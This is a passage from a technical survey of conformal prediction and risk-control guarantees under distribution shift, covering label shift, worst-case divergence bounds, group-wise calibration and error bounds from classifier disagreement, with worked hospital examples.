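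Podkopaev and Ramdas correct this with weighted conformal prediction, using weights that depend on the class, whereas the covariate-shift version uses weights that depend on the input. Because the new patient's class is unknown, the rule considers each candidate diagnosis $y$ separately. It gives the new patient the weight $w(y)$, computes a threshold for $y$, and lists $y$ if its score is at or below that threshold. With exact weights, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ on average over calibration sets and target patients.

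With estimated weights, they prove the coverage guarantee only in the limit as the data for estimating the weights grow. The proof also assumes that the cumulative weight of the sorted scores never equals $1-\alpha$ exactly, because otherwise a tiny error in the weights could move the threshold to a different score. On wine-quality data, prediction sets built with the true weights came close to the intended coverage, and those built with estimated weights fell slightly below it.

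A hospital can avoid the weights by calibrating a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only the source patients who have it. Under label shift, these patients are exchangeable with target patients who have the same diagnosis. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ for each diagnosis, and therefore for any mix of diagnoses in the target population. The guarantee holds for finite samples and needs no target data.

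The lists are usually longer, because a rule that meets the target for every class can't offset a shortfall in a difficult class by exceeding the target in an easy one. At a 90% target, a rare diagnosis with fewer than nine calibration patients has an infinite threshold, so it appears on every list.

### Preparing for a range of class frequencies

Sometimes a hospital has to choose a correction before it knows how common a disease will be. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, minimise the worst loss over all class frequencies within a chosen distance of a reference. In their theory, the reference gives every class the same frequency. With this reference, a distance of zero targets average performance across classes, and a very large distance targets performance on the worst class.

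They prove that the best predictor still has the form of a Bayes correction,

$$f_y(x) \propto \frac{g_y}{p_y}\,P(Y=y\mid x),$$

where $p_y$ is the source frequency of class $y$ and $g$ is a least favourable set of frequencies within the allowed distance. Their algorithm searches for $g$ by raising the weight of classes with high losses, correcting the predictions accordingly, and repeating.

For all but a small share of calibration sets, the worst-case loss of the result exceeds the lowest achievable by any predictor by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, for a fixed family of corrections, plus a multiple of

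$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\eta(X)-\eta(X)\|_1 .$$

This term is the distance between the base predictor's probabilities $\hat\eta$ and the true probabilities given the full record, $\eta$. Wei and colleagues describe it as a measure of calibration, but it is stricter than that, because a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be far from $\eta$. More calibration data doesn't reduce the term, because rescaling the outputs can't add information that the base predictor lacks.

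The theorem implies that the correction's worst-case loss is no higher than the base predictor's, up to the two error terms, because the base predictor's worst-case loss can't be below the lowest achievable. But the correction may do worse than the base predictor at the frequencies that actually occur. Suppose the invented hospital expects between 10% and 50% of its patients to be diseased. Flagging every high scorer gives an error rate of 20% at any frequency. Flagging nobody gives an error rate equal to the frequency of disease, so it could be as high as 50%. Minimizing the worst-case error rate therefore means choosing the first rule, which makes twice as many errors as the second if the frequency turns out to be 10%.

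### Labels on a continuous scale

When the label is a measurement, such as blood pressure or a house price, label shift involves a weight $w(y)$ for every possible value. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies weights proportional to $e^{\beta y}$, called linear tilts. If the source labels are normally distributed, a linear tilt moves their mean without changing their spread.

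For any $\beta$ other than zero, exact weighted conformal prediction gives sets of infinite length, even if $\beta$ is known. The rule gives each candidate value its own weight, and $e^{\beta y}$ grows without limit in one direction. As under covariate shift, a weight above one ninth of the total calibration weight makes the threshold infinite at a 90% target, so the set includes every candidate value with such a weight. For positive $\beta$, this includes every value above

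$$\frac1\beta\ln\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta Y_i}\Big).$$

With 1,000 standard normal labels and $\beta = 1$, the infinite part contains everything more than about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. With $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at about 47 standard deviations, which is too far out to appear on a plot.

The sets can be kept finite if the label has known limits, because cutting them off there doesn't reduce coverage. Choi also proves that the sets are bounded for normal predictive distributions if the log-weight has a negative quadratic term, which makes extreme labels rarer at the target. For normally distributed labels, that requires the target's spread to be smaller than the source's.

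Practical methods leave out the candidate's own weight to get finite intervals, but they lose the general guarantee as a result. Choi's version also allows for an unknown $\beta$ by computing an interval for each value in a range chosen in advance and taking the union of these intervals. The table shows average coverage on three data sets at a 90% target, with a tilt of $\beta = -1.5$ created by resampling.

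| Method | Solubility of chemicals | House prices | Superconductor temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.5% | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| True tilt | 89.2% | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| Tilt estimated from 300 unlabelled inputs | 88.9% | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Union over tilts from −2 to 0 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 93.8% |
| Union over tilts from −1 to 0 | 87.2% | 83.6% | 89.2% |

Restoring the candidate's weight in the true-tilt method would have raised coverage by 6.3 percentage points for house prices, 2.5 for solubility and 0.4 for superconductors. Taking the union over tilts from −2 to 0 gave coverage above 90% on all three data sets, with intervals 18% to 22% longer than those for the true tilt. For the narrower range, which excludes the true tilt, coverage was below 90% on all three. Choi offers no way to choose the range from unlabelled data.

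## Bounds for shifts known only by their size or family

Reweighting and the Bayes correction both require knowing which part of the distribution has changed. A hospital often doesn't know this, because its patients and its doctors' definitions of disease may both differ from those at the source. The hospital can still bound its risk if it assumes that the whole shift is small, or that the shift belongs to a family it can describe in advance.

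### The total variation bound

The earlier limit on how far a shift can raise an error rate extends to any loss between 0 and 1. For any fixed predictor $g$,

$$R_Q(g) \le R_P(g) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The proof is easiest with an equivalent definition of total variation distance, used in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025). We can draw a source example and a target example as a pair, in any way that gives each its correct distribution. The distance is the smallest probability, over all such pairings, that the two examples differ. Under the best pairing, the examples are identical with probability $1-\mathrm{TV}$, and so are their losses. When the examples differ, the target loss exceeds the source loss by at most 1. Averaging over pairs gives the bound.

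If a threshold has a risk of at most 10% at the source and the distance is 0.05, its risk at the target is at most 15%. The inequality holds for every fixed predictor, and therefore for whichever one the calibration set produces, so it extends both expected-risk and high-probability guarantees to the target. At this distance, a hospital that wants a risk of at most 10% at the target can calibrate for 5% at the source. If the distance is 0.1 or more, no positive calibration level is strict enough for the bound to guarantee 10%.

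Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the same inequality for losses between $A$ and $B$, with the distance multiplied by $B-A$. If the corrected and base predictors' losses both lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so a shift can reduce the correction's advantage by at most twice the distance. With a distance of 0.05, a correction that lowers the risk by 12 percentage points at the source lowers it by at least 2 at the target. Many corrections lower the source risk by less than 10 points, and for them the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement at the target.

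### Giving more weight to recent examples

When the distribution drifts, the calibration examples don't all come from the same distribution, and older ones may be less like the new patient. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets the user give each calibration example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, while the new example has weight 1. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores, as under covariate shift, but the weights are fixed in advance, for instance by how old each example is, rather than estimated as likelihood ratios.

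Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ the same sequence after the new example and example $i$ have traded places. Then

$$\Pr(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^i),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

If no swap changes the distribution of the sequence, a weighted version of the ranking argument shows that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any fixed weights. Each swap that does change the distribution lowers this bound by at most the corresponding distance. When the data are exchangeable, wrong fixed weights therefore cannot push coverage below $1-\alpha$, whereas a wrongly estimated likelihood ratio can.

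The theorem makes no assumption about the sequence, not even independence. For independent examples, Barber and colleagues show that each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example. This factor of two makes their bound weaker than the simple one when all the calibration examples come from a single source. At a distance of 0.05, it allows a loss of nearly 10 points of coverage instead of 5. But their proof uses only the distance between the two sequences of scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the full records, so drift in measurements that the model ignores may not lower the guaranteed coverage.

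Suppose 1,000 calibration patients arrived one at a time and the distribution moved by at most 0.0001 per patient, so the oldest patient's distribution is at most 0.1 away from the new patient's. A patient who arrived $k$ places before the new one gets the weight $\rho^k$. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, indicates how much the coverage varies by chance around a 90% target.

| $\rho$ | Coverage lost to drift, at most | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of coverage |
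|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10 points | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 0.999 | 8.4 points | 924 | 1.0 points |
| 0.99 | 2.0 points | 199 | 2.1 points |
| 0.95 | 0.4 points | 39 | 4.8 points |

A value of $\rho$ near 0.99 seems a reasonable compromise here. At $\rho = 0.9$ the drift term falls below 0.2 points, but the new patient's share of the weight exceeds 10%, so every set contains every label. Setting all the weights to zero removes the drift term, but every set again contains every label.

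A hospital doesn't know its rate of drift, so it can't fill in the middle of this table. Barber and colleagues argue that knowing the kind of drift is usually enough to choose sensible weights. This is plausible, but a hospital that knows only the kind of drift can't calculate a bound on its coverage. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to 90%.

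Farinhas and colleagues extend the method to bounded losses that never increase as the threshold rises. They use the weighted version of conformal risk control described earlier, with these fixed weights in place of likelihood ratios. The expected loss is then at most $\alpha+(B-A)\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^i)$. They also justify geometric weights by minimising the drift term while rewarding evenly spread weights, as measured by entropy. Under steady drift, this gives weights that shrink by a constant factor per step.

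The target in the simulations was to miss at most 20% of the true labels. Equal weights missed 24.6% when the relationship between inputs and labels changed abruptly twice, and 22.5% when it drifted steadily. Decaying weights with $\rho = 0.99$ missed 19.6% and 18.2%. On data that didn't change, equal weights missed 19.1% and decaying weights 18.1%, so decaying weights were slightly more conservative than necessary.

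### Worst-case thresholds

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) chooses a threshold that works for every target within a given distance of the source. The distance is an $f$-divergence, $\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]$, where $w$ is the likelihood ratio and $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(w) = (w-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence from the discussion of reweighting.

Suppose a threshold misses the true label in a share $r$ of source cases. Because $f$ is convex, the smallest shift that raises this share to $r'$ multiplies the probability of every missed case by the same factor, $r'/r$, and that of every covered case by $(1-r')/(1-r)$. Its chi-square divergence is $(r'-r)^2/(r(1-r))$. Setting this equal to the radius $\rho$ gives the worst possible miss rate at the target:

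$$r' = r+\sqrt{\rho\,r(1-r)} .$$

The formula doesn't involve the distribution of the scores, so the robust threshold is a higher quantile of the calibration scores. For a radius of 0.36 and a 10% limit, it is the 982nd smallest of 1,000 scores, compared with the 901st without a shift. The guarantee is on expected risk, with a small correction for sample size.

The table compares chi-square balls with total variation balls. Each chi-square ball lies entirely inside the total variation ball in the row above it.

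| Largest shift allowed | A 10% source miss rate can become | Source miss rate needed for 10% at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.05 | 15% | 5% |
| Chi-square 0.01 | 13% | 7.4% |
| Total variation 0.30 | 40% | impossible |
| Chi-square 0.36 | 28% | 1.9% |

The last two rows use the distances from the earlier example in which hard patients became more common. The risk in that example rose only to 13.6%, so even the tighter chi-square bound was quite pessimistic. The chi-square bound is tighter because making rare errors much more common requires large likelihood ratios, which chi-square divergence penalises heavily, while total variation distance only measures how much probability has moved.

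A ball around the joint distribution also leaves out what the hospital knows about the shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) argues that it is more efficient to treat changes in the inputs separately from changes in the labels given the inputs. For example, a hospital that can estimate the likelihood ratio for its inputs could then apply the worst-case allowance only to changes in the labels given those inputs.

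An $f$-divergence of this kind is infinite if the target contains something the source never had, such as images with a new sort of noise. Aolaritei and colleagues use Lévy-Prokhorov balls instead. A shift in such a ball may move every example by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ and then replace a share $\rho$ of the examples with anything at all. If the scores themselves shift in this way, the worst-case threshold is

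$$\text{the } (1-\alpha+\rho)\text{-quantile of the source scores} + \varepsilon .$$

With a 10% limit, $\rho=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the source scores plus 0.2. When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the same as the total variation method of calibrating for a 5% limit.

If the score changes by at most $k$ times as much as the image does, a shift of size $\varepsilon$ in the images becomes a shift of at most $k\varepsilon$ in the scores. Aolaritei and colleagues found that an estimated $k$ made the bound rather loose, so they set $k$ to 2 by hand. Coverage stayed at or above 90% in their tests on noisy images with some wrong labels. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ that gave exactly 90% coverage led to lists of about 7 of the 182 possible species, but finding these pairs required labels from the new locations.

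### A certified bound for retrieval-augmented language models

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up material related to a request and adds it to the prompt before writing an answer. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) bounds the average loss of such answers when the distribution of requests shifts. The loss is 1 minus a measure of overlap with a reference text. Settings such as the number of retrieved examples replace the threshold, and the loss needn't be monotone in them.

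They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, whose square is $1-\sum\sqrt{p\,q}$. If the losses at the source have mean $R$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the distance is at most $\rho$, the mean loss at the target is at most

$$R+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-R)+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\;\sigma .$$

For $R=0.6$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\rho=0.1$, the new bound is 0.66. The total variation bound is 0.74, because a Hellinger distance of 0.1 allows a total variation distance of 0.14. The new bound is better when losses vary little, because there are then few very bad cases that a shift could make more common.

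The certified bound replaces $R$ and $\sigma$ with estimates and adds margins for sampling error, which gives a high-probability guarantee. With 1,000 calibration examples and $\delta=0.1$, the bound in this example rises from 0.66 to about 0.81, so the margins for sampling error add more than the shift does. (Kang and colleagues write the guarantee as if it concerned a single answer, but the confidence bounds they adapt are for average loss.)

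In tests with the language model Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets, the bound held and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. Kang and colleagues created the shifts by reweighting the test data, so they could compute the exact size of each shift.

They also prove that retrieval lowers the certified bound with high probability, including under shift. The proof treats the language model as a single layer and each example as a single token. It compares two upper bounds, so showing that retrieval lowers the risk itself would also require a lower bound on the risk of the model without retrieval.

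### Where the radius comes from

Unlabelled records aren't enough to set the radius for any of these divergences, because they can only be used to measure the distance between the source and target input distributions. That distance is never larger than the distance between the full distributions, so it can show that a radius is too small but not that it is large enough. In the conditional-shift example at the start, the input distributions were identical, but the total variation distance between the full distributions was 0.10.

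Cauchois and colleagues estimate a radius from differences within the calibration set. Their reasoning is that future data could well shift as much as one part of the present data differs from the rest. They search for the region of inputs, containing at least a chosen share of the calibration patients, where coverage is worst. Then they raise the threshold until that region is covered too, and compute the radius for which this threshold would be the robust one. If the worst tenth of patients needs a threshold that covers 98% of everyone, the implied chi-square radius at a 90% target is

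$$\frac{(0.98-0.90)^2}{0.98\times0.02}\approx 0.33 .$$

Searching every direction in a large input space takes too long, so the method either samples directions at random or uses a regression to find one in which the scores increase. The paper describes the method as well motivated but heuristic. It protects against a shift in which the worst region it found comes to dominate the data. We can only guess whether the radius also covers a new definition of disease.

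A radius that is too small still gives some protection. The formula for $r'$ holds for the true radius, whatever radius the hospital planned for. If the hospital planned for a chi-square radius of 0.01, its source miss rate is 7.4%. If the true radius is 0.36, the target miss rate can then reach 23%, compared with 28% if the hospital had made no allowance. With a Lévy-Prokhorov ball, each percentage point by which $\rho$ is too small can reduce coverage by up to one point. An $\varepsilon$ that is too small can reduce coverage by up to the share of source scores in a band just below the planned quantile, which may be large if many scores cluster there.

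Aolaritei and colleagues leave estimating their two parameters to future work, so in practice these theorems are most useful for finding the largest shift under which a threshold's guarantee still holds. A hospital can compute that shift for its own threshold and ask its doctors whether a larger one is plausible.

### Guarantees for groups and reweightings

A hospital may expect more elderly patients, or more patients from the emergency department, without knowing how many more. A guarantee on average risk helps little here, because a 10% average allows a 100% risk in a group that makes up a tenth of cases if everyone else has zero risk.

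If the average risk is at most $\alpha$, the risk in a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data can be as high as $\alpha/p$. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that send emails and make payments. About 12% of the fields in its data name a target, such as a recipient or an account. If hostile text corrupts at most 1% of all fields on average, it can corrupt about 8% of the target fields.

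A hospital can calibrate a separate threshold for each group if the groups don't overlap. But one patient may be over 80, diabetic and from the emergency department, and the three groups' thresholds would then conflict. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès solved this problem for missed labels in 2023. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) explains the 2023 method and extends it to other losses.

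The threshold becomes a function of the patient's record, $\lambda(x)=\theta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(x)$. In the simplest case, $\phi_j(x)$ is 1 for members of group $j$ and 0 for everyone else. The method chooses the coefficients by quantile regression, with a penalty of $1-\alpha$ for each unit a patient's true score is above the threshold and $\alpha$ for each unit it is below.

Raising $\theta_j$ slightly raises the threshold only for group $j$. The penalty then falls by $1-\alpha$ for each member whose label the set misses and rises by $\alpha$ for each member whose label it contains. These changes must cancel at the minimum, so the share of misses in group $j$ is $\alpha$, apart from ties. The same argument applies to every coefficient, so the result holds for every group even when groups overlap.

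To extend this balance to a new patient, the method includes the patient in the regression with each candidate label in turn, and lists the label if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. With the true label, the new patient is exchangeable with the others. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(X)\,(L-\alpha)\big]\le 0$$

for every nonnegative function $v$ that is a combination of the $\phi_j$, where $L$ is the new patient's loss. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[v(X)]$ turns this into a bound of $\alpha$ on the risk at any target whose likelihood ratio is proportional to $v$. A single fit covers all these targets, so the hospital doesn't have to know which one it will face. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction needs the ratio for one particular target.

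The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and it requires the distribution of labels given inputs to stay the same. Blot and colleagues also allow $v$ to depend on the label, so the family includes changes in class frequencies.

They also choose the $\phi_j$ automatically. For images, they train a network to predict the threshold that each image needs and use its last hidden layer as the $\phi_j$. For tabular data, they train a random forest to predict the model's errors and treat each leaf as a group. In outlining polyps, with a target of finding 90% of polyp pixels, their method found 90.6% on average. Of the pixels it marked, 45.7% belonged to a polyp, compared with 39.5% for ordinary conformal risk control. These experiments split one pool of images at random, so they show the benefit of adapting to difficult images but don't test the guarantee under shift.

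### Multicalibration

Probabilities can have a similar guarantee. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, define a predictor $p$ as multiaccurate for a collection of groups if

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[(Y-p(X))\,\mathbf 1\{X\in C\}]\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every group $C$ in the collection. The average prediction in a group with share $P(C)$ is then off by at most $\varepsilon/P(C)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a tenth of the patients, that is 10 percentage points, so small groups need a much smaller $\varepsilon$. Multicalibration is stricter and requires the predictions to be calibrated within each group.

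Hu and colleagues summarise a 2022 result by Kim and colleagues, who showed that a multicalibrated predictor can adapt to covariate shifts it has never seen, a property they call universal adaptability. The shift's propensity score, which is the probability that a given record comes from the target and not the source, has to belong to a family chosen in advance. The idea is easiest to see for an average. If the errors average out under every weight $w$ in the family, then

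$$\mathbb{E}_Q[p(X)]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)p(X)]\approx\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)Y]=\mathbb{E}_Q[Y].$$

A hospital could estimate how common a disease is among its own patients by averaging the predictions over unlabelled records, without estimating any weights. This average may not match the true rate if the distribution of labels given inputs has changed. Even an accurate average is little evidence that the predictions for individual patients are accurate.

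Multiaccuracy corrections have a simple guarantee relative to the uncorrected predictions on the source distribution. Suppose the average prediction in a group is too high by $d$, and the correction subtracts an estimate $\hat d$ from every member's prediction. The mean squared error within the group falls by $d^2-(d-\hat d)^2$, which is positive whenever the correction shrinks the group's average error. If the group is a tenth of the patients and $d=\hat d=0.2$, the error falls by 0.04 in the group and by 0.004 overall. In a target population made up of this group, with the same labels given inputs, the error falls by the full 0.04. The correction would increase the error in a target population dominated by group members whose predictions were already right.

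### Why no method can guarantee every input

The largest family of covariate shifts includes shifts that concentrate the whole population on a single kind of record. A guarantee for the whole family would have to hold for every input separately, which is presumably what a patient would want. Vovk showed in 2012 that no algorithm can provide such a guarantee in full generality, as Blot and colleagues note.

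The reason comes from an argument about total variation distance. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. Take one ECG $x$, a small region around it that contains one patient in a million, and any diagnosis $y$. Let a second distribution differ from the real one only in that every patient in this region has $y$. A calibration set of 1,000 patients has at most a 0.1% chance of including anyone from the region, so the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration sets in the two cases is at most 0.001.

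The method has to list $y$ for the patient with ECG $x$ in at least 90% of calibration sets in the imagined world, and therefore in at least 89.9% in the real world. The same is true of every other diagnosis, so the average list contains at least 89.9% of all possible diagnoses. If the label is a number without known limits, the average interval is infinitely long. A rule that ignores the ECG and lists every possible label nine times out of ten does about as well.

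The argument assumes that exact records almost never repeat. If the model reduces every ECG to a high or low score, a hospital can calibrate for each score separately. The argument also assumes that labels can change abruptly between nearly identical records. If the distribution of scores changes only gradually from one record to the next, the hospital can calibrate on patients with similar ECGs, and the total variation bound limits the loss of coverage to the distance between their score distribution and the new patient's.

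## Correcting without individual labels from the target

Source labels and unlabelled target records can't guarantee calibrated probabilities without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with this example. Suppose a hospital has labels for source patients but not for its own, all its patients have the same record, and either a quarter or three quarters of them have the disease. The available data are the same in both cases, so any correction method gives the same probability $q$. Its errors are $|q-1/4|$ and $|q-3/4|$, which add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

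The same reasoning rules out a comparative guarantee. Without assumptions, no method that changes the base predictor's forecasts is sure to do at least as well as leaving them alone. If the base predictor outputs 30% for some record, the unlabelled data cannot exclude that 30% is exactly right, in which case any change makes the forecast worse.

Knowing how common the disease is overall doesn't help much. In another of Afrin and Shihab's examples, the predictor gives half of the patients a probability of 25% and the other half 75%. Both probabilities are correct at the source and at one target, but at a second target the two true frequencies are swapped. Half of the patients at each target have the disease, yet every forecast at the second is off by 50 percentage points.

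### When the type of shift is unknown

Even if the shift is assumed to be either a covariate shift or a label shift, the target inputs may not be enough to tell which it is. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the source inputs are a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each class, and the target inputs are the same mixture in different proportions. Reweighting by inputs and reweighting by classes generally give different estimates of a classifier's target error, so a method that converges to the right answer under covariate shift converges to a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa.

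The invented hospitals with 320 high scorers in 1,000 show the same thing. A rule that calls everyone healthy is wrong for 39.2% of patients under the covariate shift and 20% under the label shift. (Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. Flagging every high scorer is wrong for 20% of patients in both cases.)

The right probability forecasts are 80% for high scorers and 20% for low scorers under one shift, and 50% and about 6% under the other. The best compromise, 65% and 13%, is off by about 10 points on average whichever shift occurred.

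### Using the model's predictions as labels

Pseudo-calibration labels each target record with the base predictor's own top class, then runs split conformal prediction as if these pseudo-labels were true. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse it for shifts such as a change of sensor, which alter how each class looks but not how common it is. Their score is minus the margin, where the margin of a label is its raw output minus the largest raw output of any other label. They assume that

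- class frequencies are the same at the source and the target;
- inputs within each class move only a limited distance, which averages at most $\rho$ over the classes;
- the margin changes by at most $L$ times the distance an input moves.

Coverage at the target, averaged over draws of the unlabelled records and the new patient, is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\ell_P-L\rho .$$

Here $\ell_P$ is the average ramp loss on the source distribution. This loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls to 0 as the margin of a correct prediction grows from 0 to 1.

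The new patient's pseudo-label is exchangeable with the others, so the set contains the model's own prediction with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When the set contains that prediction, it can miss the true label only if the prediction is wrong. The model's error rate on the target is at most its ramp loss there, which is at most $\ell_P+L\rho$. Coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha-\ell_P-L\rho$, which is 77% when $\alpha=0.1$, $\ell_P=0.08$ and $L\rho=0.05$.

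Apart from ties, each of these prediction sets contains either the top class alone or nothing. This is because the threshold comes from top-class scores, which are always zero or less, while every other class has a score of zero or more. Coverage therefore can't exceed the base predictor's accuracy, and reporting the predictor's top class for every patient would cover at least as many true labels.

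The bound also loses $\ell_P$ when there is no shift. If no input moves further than $\rho$, ordinary calibration on labelled source data loses at most $cL\rho$, where $c$ is the highest density of the source scores. With $c=2$, this limit is 10 points in the example, compared with 13 for pseudo-calibration.

Siahkali and colleagues improve the method by giving a random label to records on which the classifier is uncertain. They tune the cutoff for uncertainty on labelled source data. Random labels tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold. The researchers prove that coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but it can still miss the target. The table shows their results on small photographs in ten classes, with added noise and an 80% target.

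| Calibration | Coverage, moderate noise | Labels per set | Coverage, heavy noise | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 51.5% | 0.9 | 30.0% | 0.8 |
| Plain pseudo-labels | 49.5% | 0.8 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Pseudo-labels, random where uncertain | 90.9% | 3.8 | 78.4% | 4.8 |
| True target labels | 79.8% | 2.3 | 80.0% | 5.1 |

A hospital can measure $\ell_P$ on source labels and bound $L$ from the network's weights, but it has to choose $\rho$ from what it knows about its equipment. Unlabelled records can show that $\rho$ is too small but not that it is large enough, as is also true of the radius of a worst-case threshold.

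### Bracketing the unknown scores

The true label of a target patient is unknown, but the model gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score must be one of them. Correia and Louizos (2025) use this in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* to bound the loss of coverage without assuming anything about the shift.

Let $F_P(s)$ be the share of source scores at or below $s$. Let $F_{\min}(s)$ be the share of target records whose smallest score is at or below $s$, and $F_{\max}(s)$ the same for their largest score. The corresponding share of true target scores must lie between $F_{\max}(s)$ and $F_{\min}(s)$. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between source and target coverage, averaged over all levels $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Then

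$$\Delta \le \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|F_P(S)-F_{\max}(S)|+|F_P(S)-F_{\min}(S)|+F_{\min}(S)-F_{\max}(S)\,\big],$$

where $S$ is a random source score. If $F_P$ also lies between the two curves, the right-hand side is just the average height of the band between them. A looser version uses Wasserstein distances, which measure how far scores must move to turn one distribution into another. This is the optimal transport of the title.

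Without assumptions, the band is wide. Suppose a two-class model always gives its top class a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time at the source. If the score is one minus the stated probability, the two possible labels for every record score 0.1 and 0.9. The bound on $\Delta$ is then 0.9, because the unlabelled records are consistent with the model being wrong about every target patient.

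Correia and Louizos also try a narrower band. One edge uses the score of a label drawn from the model's stated probabilities, as if they were correct, and the other uses the score of a label drawn uniformly at random, as if the model's predictions carried no information. In the example, this reduces the bound to 0.36. But the true scores lie in the band only if the model is right between 50% and 90% of the time on the target, and checking that requires labels from the target. The true scores usually lay within the band in their experiments, but Correia and Louizos can't guarantee it.

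An average over all levels may also be uninformative about the 90% level a hospital cares about. They derive a bound for a single level too, but report that it is loose and of limited practical use. Sampling error adds about 16 points to the bound on $\Delta$ with 300 source labels and 300 target records at 90% confidence.

The bound seems more useful for choosing weights. Correia and Louizos weight the calibration examples to make the bound as small as possible. With a 90% coverage target, this raised coverage on photographs with moderately severe artificial corruption from 58.7% to 89.4% with the wide band and 93.5% with the narrow one. With the most severe corruption, coverage rose from 29.8% to 74.7% and 84.0%, respectively. No theorem guarantees that minimising the bound brings coverage to its target, and Correia and Louizos warn that the unweighted scores may do better when there is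 little or no shift.

### Disagreement between classifiers

Before correcting anything, a hospital might want to know how often the base predictor is wrong. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) summarises the classical bound on target error, which is the sum of three terms: the source error, the lowest combined error that any one classifier in a chosen family achieves on both populations, and a discrepancy between the two input distributions. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that such bounds are usually too loose to be informative, partly because they must hold for every classifier in the family.

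Their own bound concerns only the base predictor $f$. Suppose one function $y^*$ gives the true label of every record, at the source and the target alike. An error is a disagreement with $y^*$, so the rise in error from source to target equals the rise in disagreement with $y^*$. They replace the unknown $y^*$ with a critic $h$, a second classifier trained to agree with $f$ on source records and disagree with it on target records. If the critic's disagreement with $f$ rises at least as much as that of $y^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

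$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f)\le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(f)+\widehat{\mathrm{dis}}_Q(f,h)-\widehat{\mathrm{dis}}_P(f,h)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Pn_Q}} .$$

The hats mark averages over $n_P$ labelled source examples and $n_Q$ unlabelled target records, which must be separate from the critic's training data. Suppose $f$ is wrong on 10% of source patients, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of source patients and 25% of target patients. With 1,000 patients in each sample and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is $0.10+(0.25-0.04)+0.076$, or about 39%.

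The critics are linear functions of the network's features or outputs. The assumption is that the truth is probably no worse for $f$ than the worst simple rule that fits the source. This is plausible, but a hospital can't verify it without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling terms, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They also find that the bound tends to fail when the critic is slow to learn to agree with $f$ on the source, a warning sign that can be checked without labels.

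In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on image data with $\delta=0.01$, the version of the bound that used the network's outputs held for 98.9% of the shifts and was about 15 percentage points from the true error on average. Four methods that estimate the error without bounding it underestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases. The bound held only 75% of the time for networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. Rosenfeld and Garg expected these failures because that training leaves few differences between source and target features for a critic to use.

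The critic can't be trained to maximise disagreement directly, so training minimises a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, this substitute can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement doesn't have this flaw, and it gave the larger disagreement in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. In their replication, though, the bound failed more often than the guarantee allows at small $\delta$ with either substitute.

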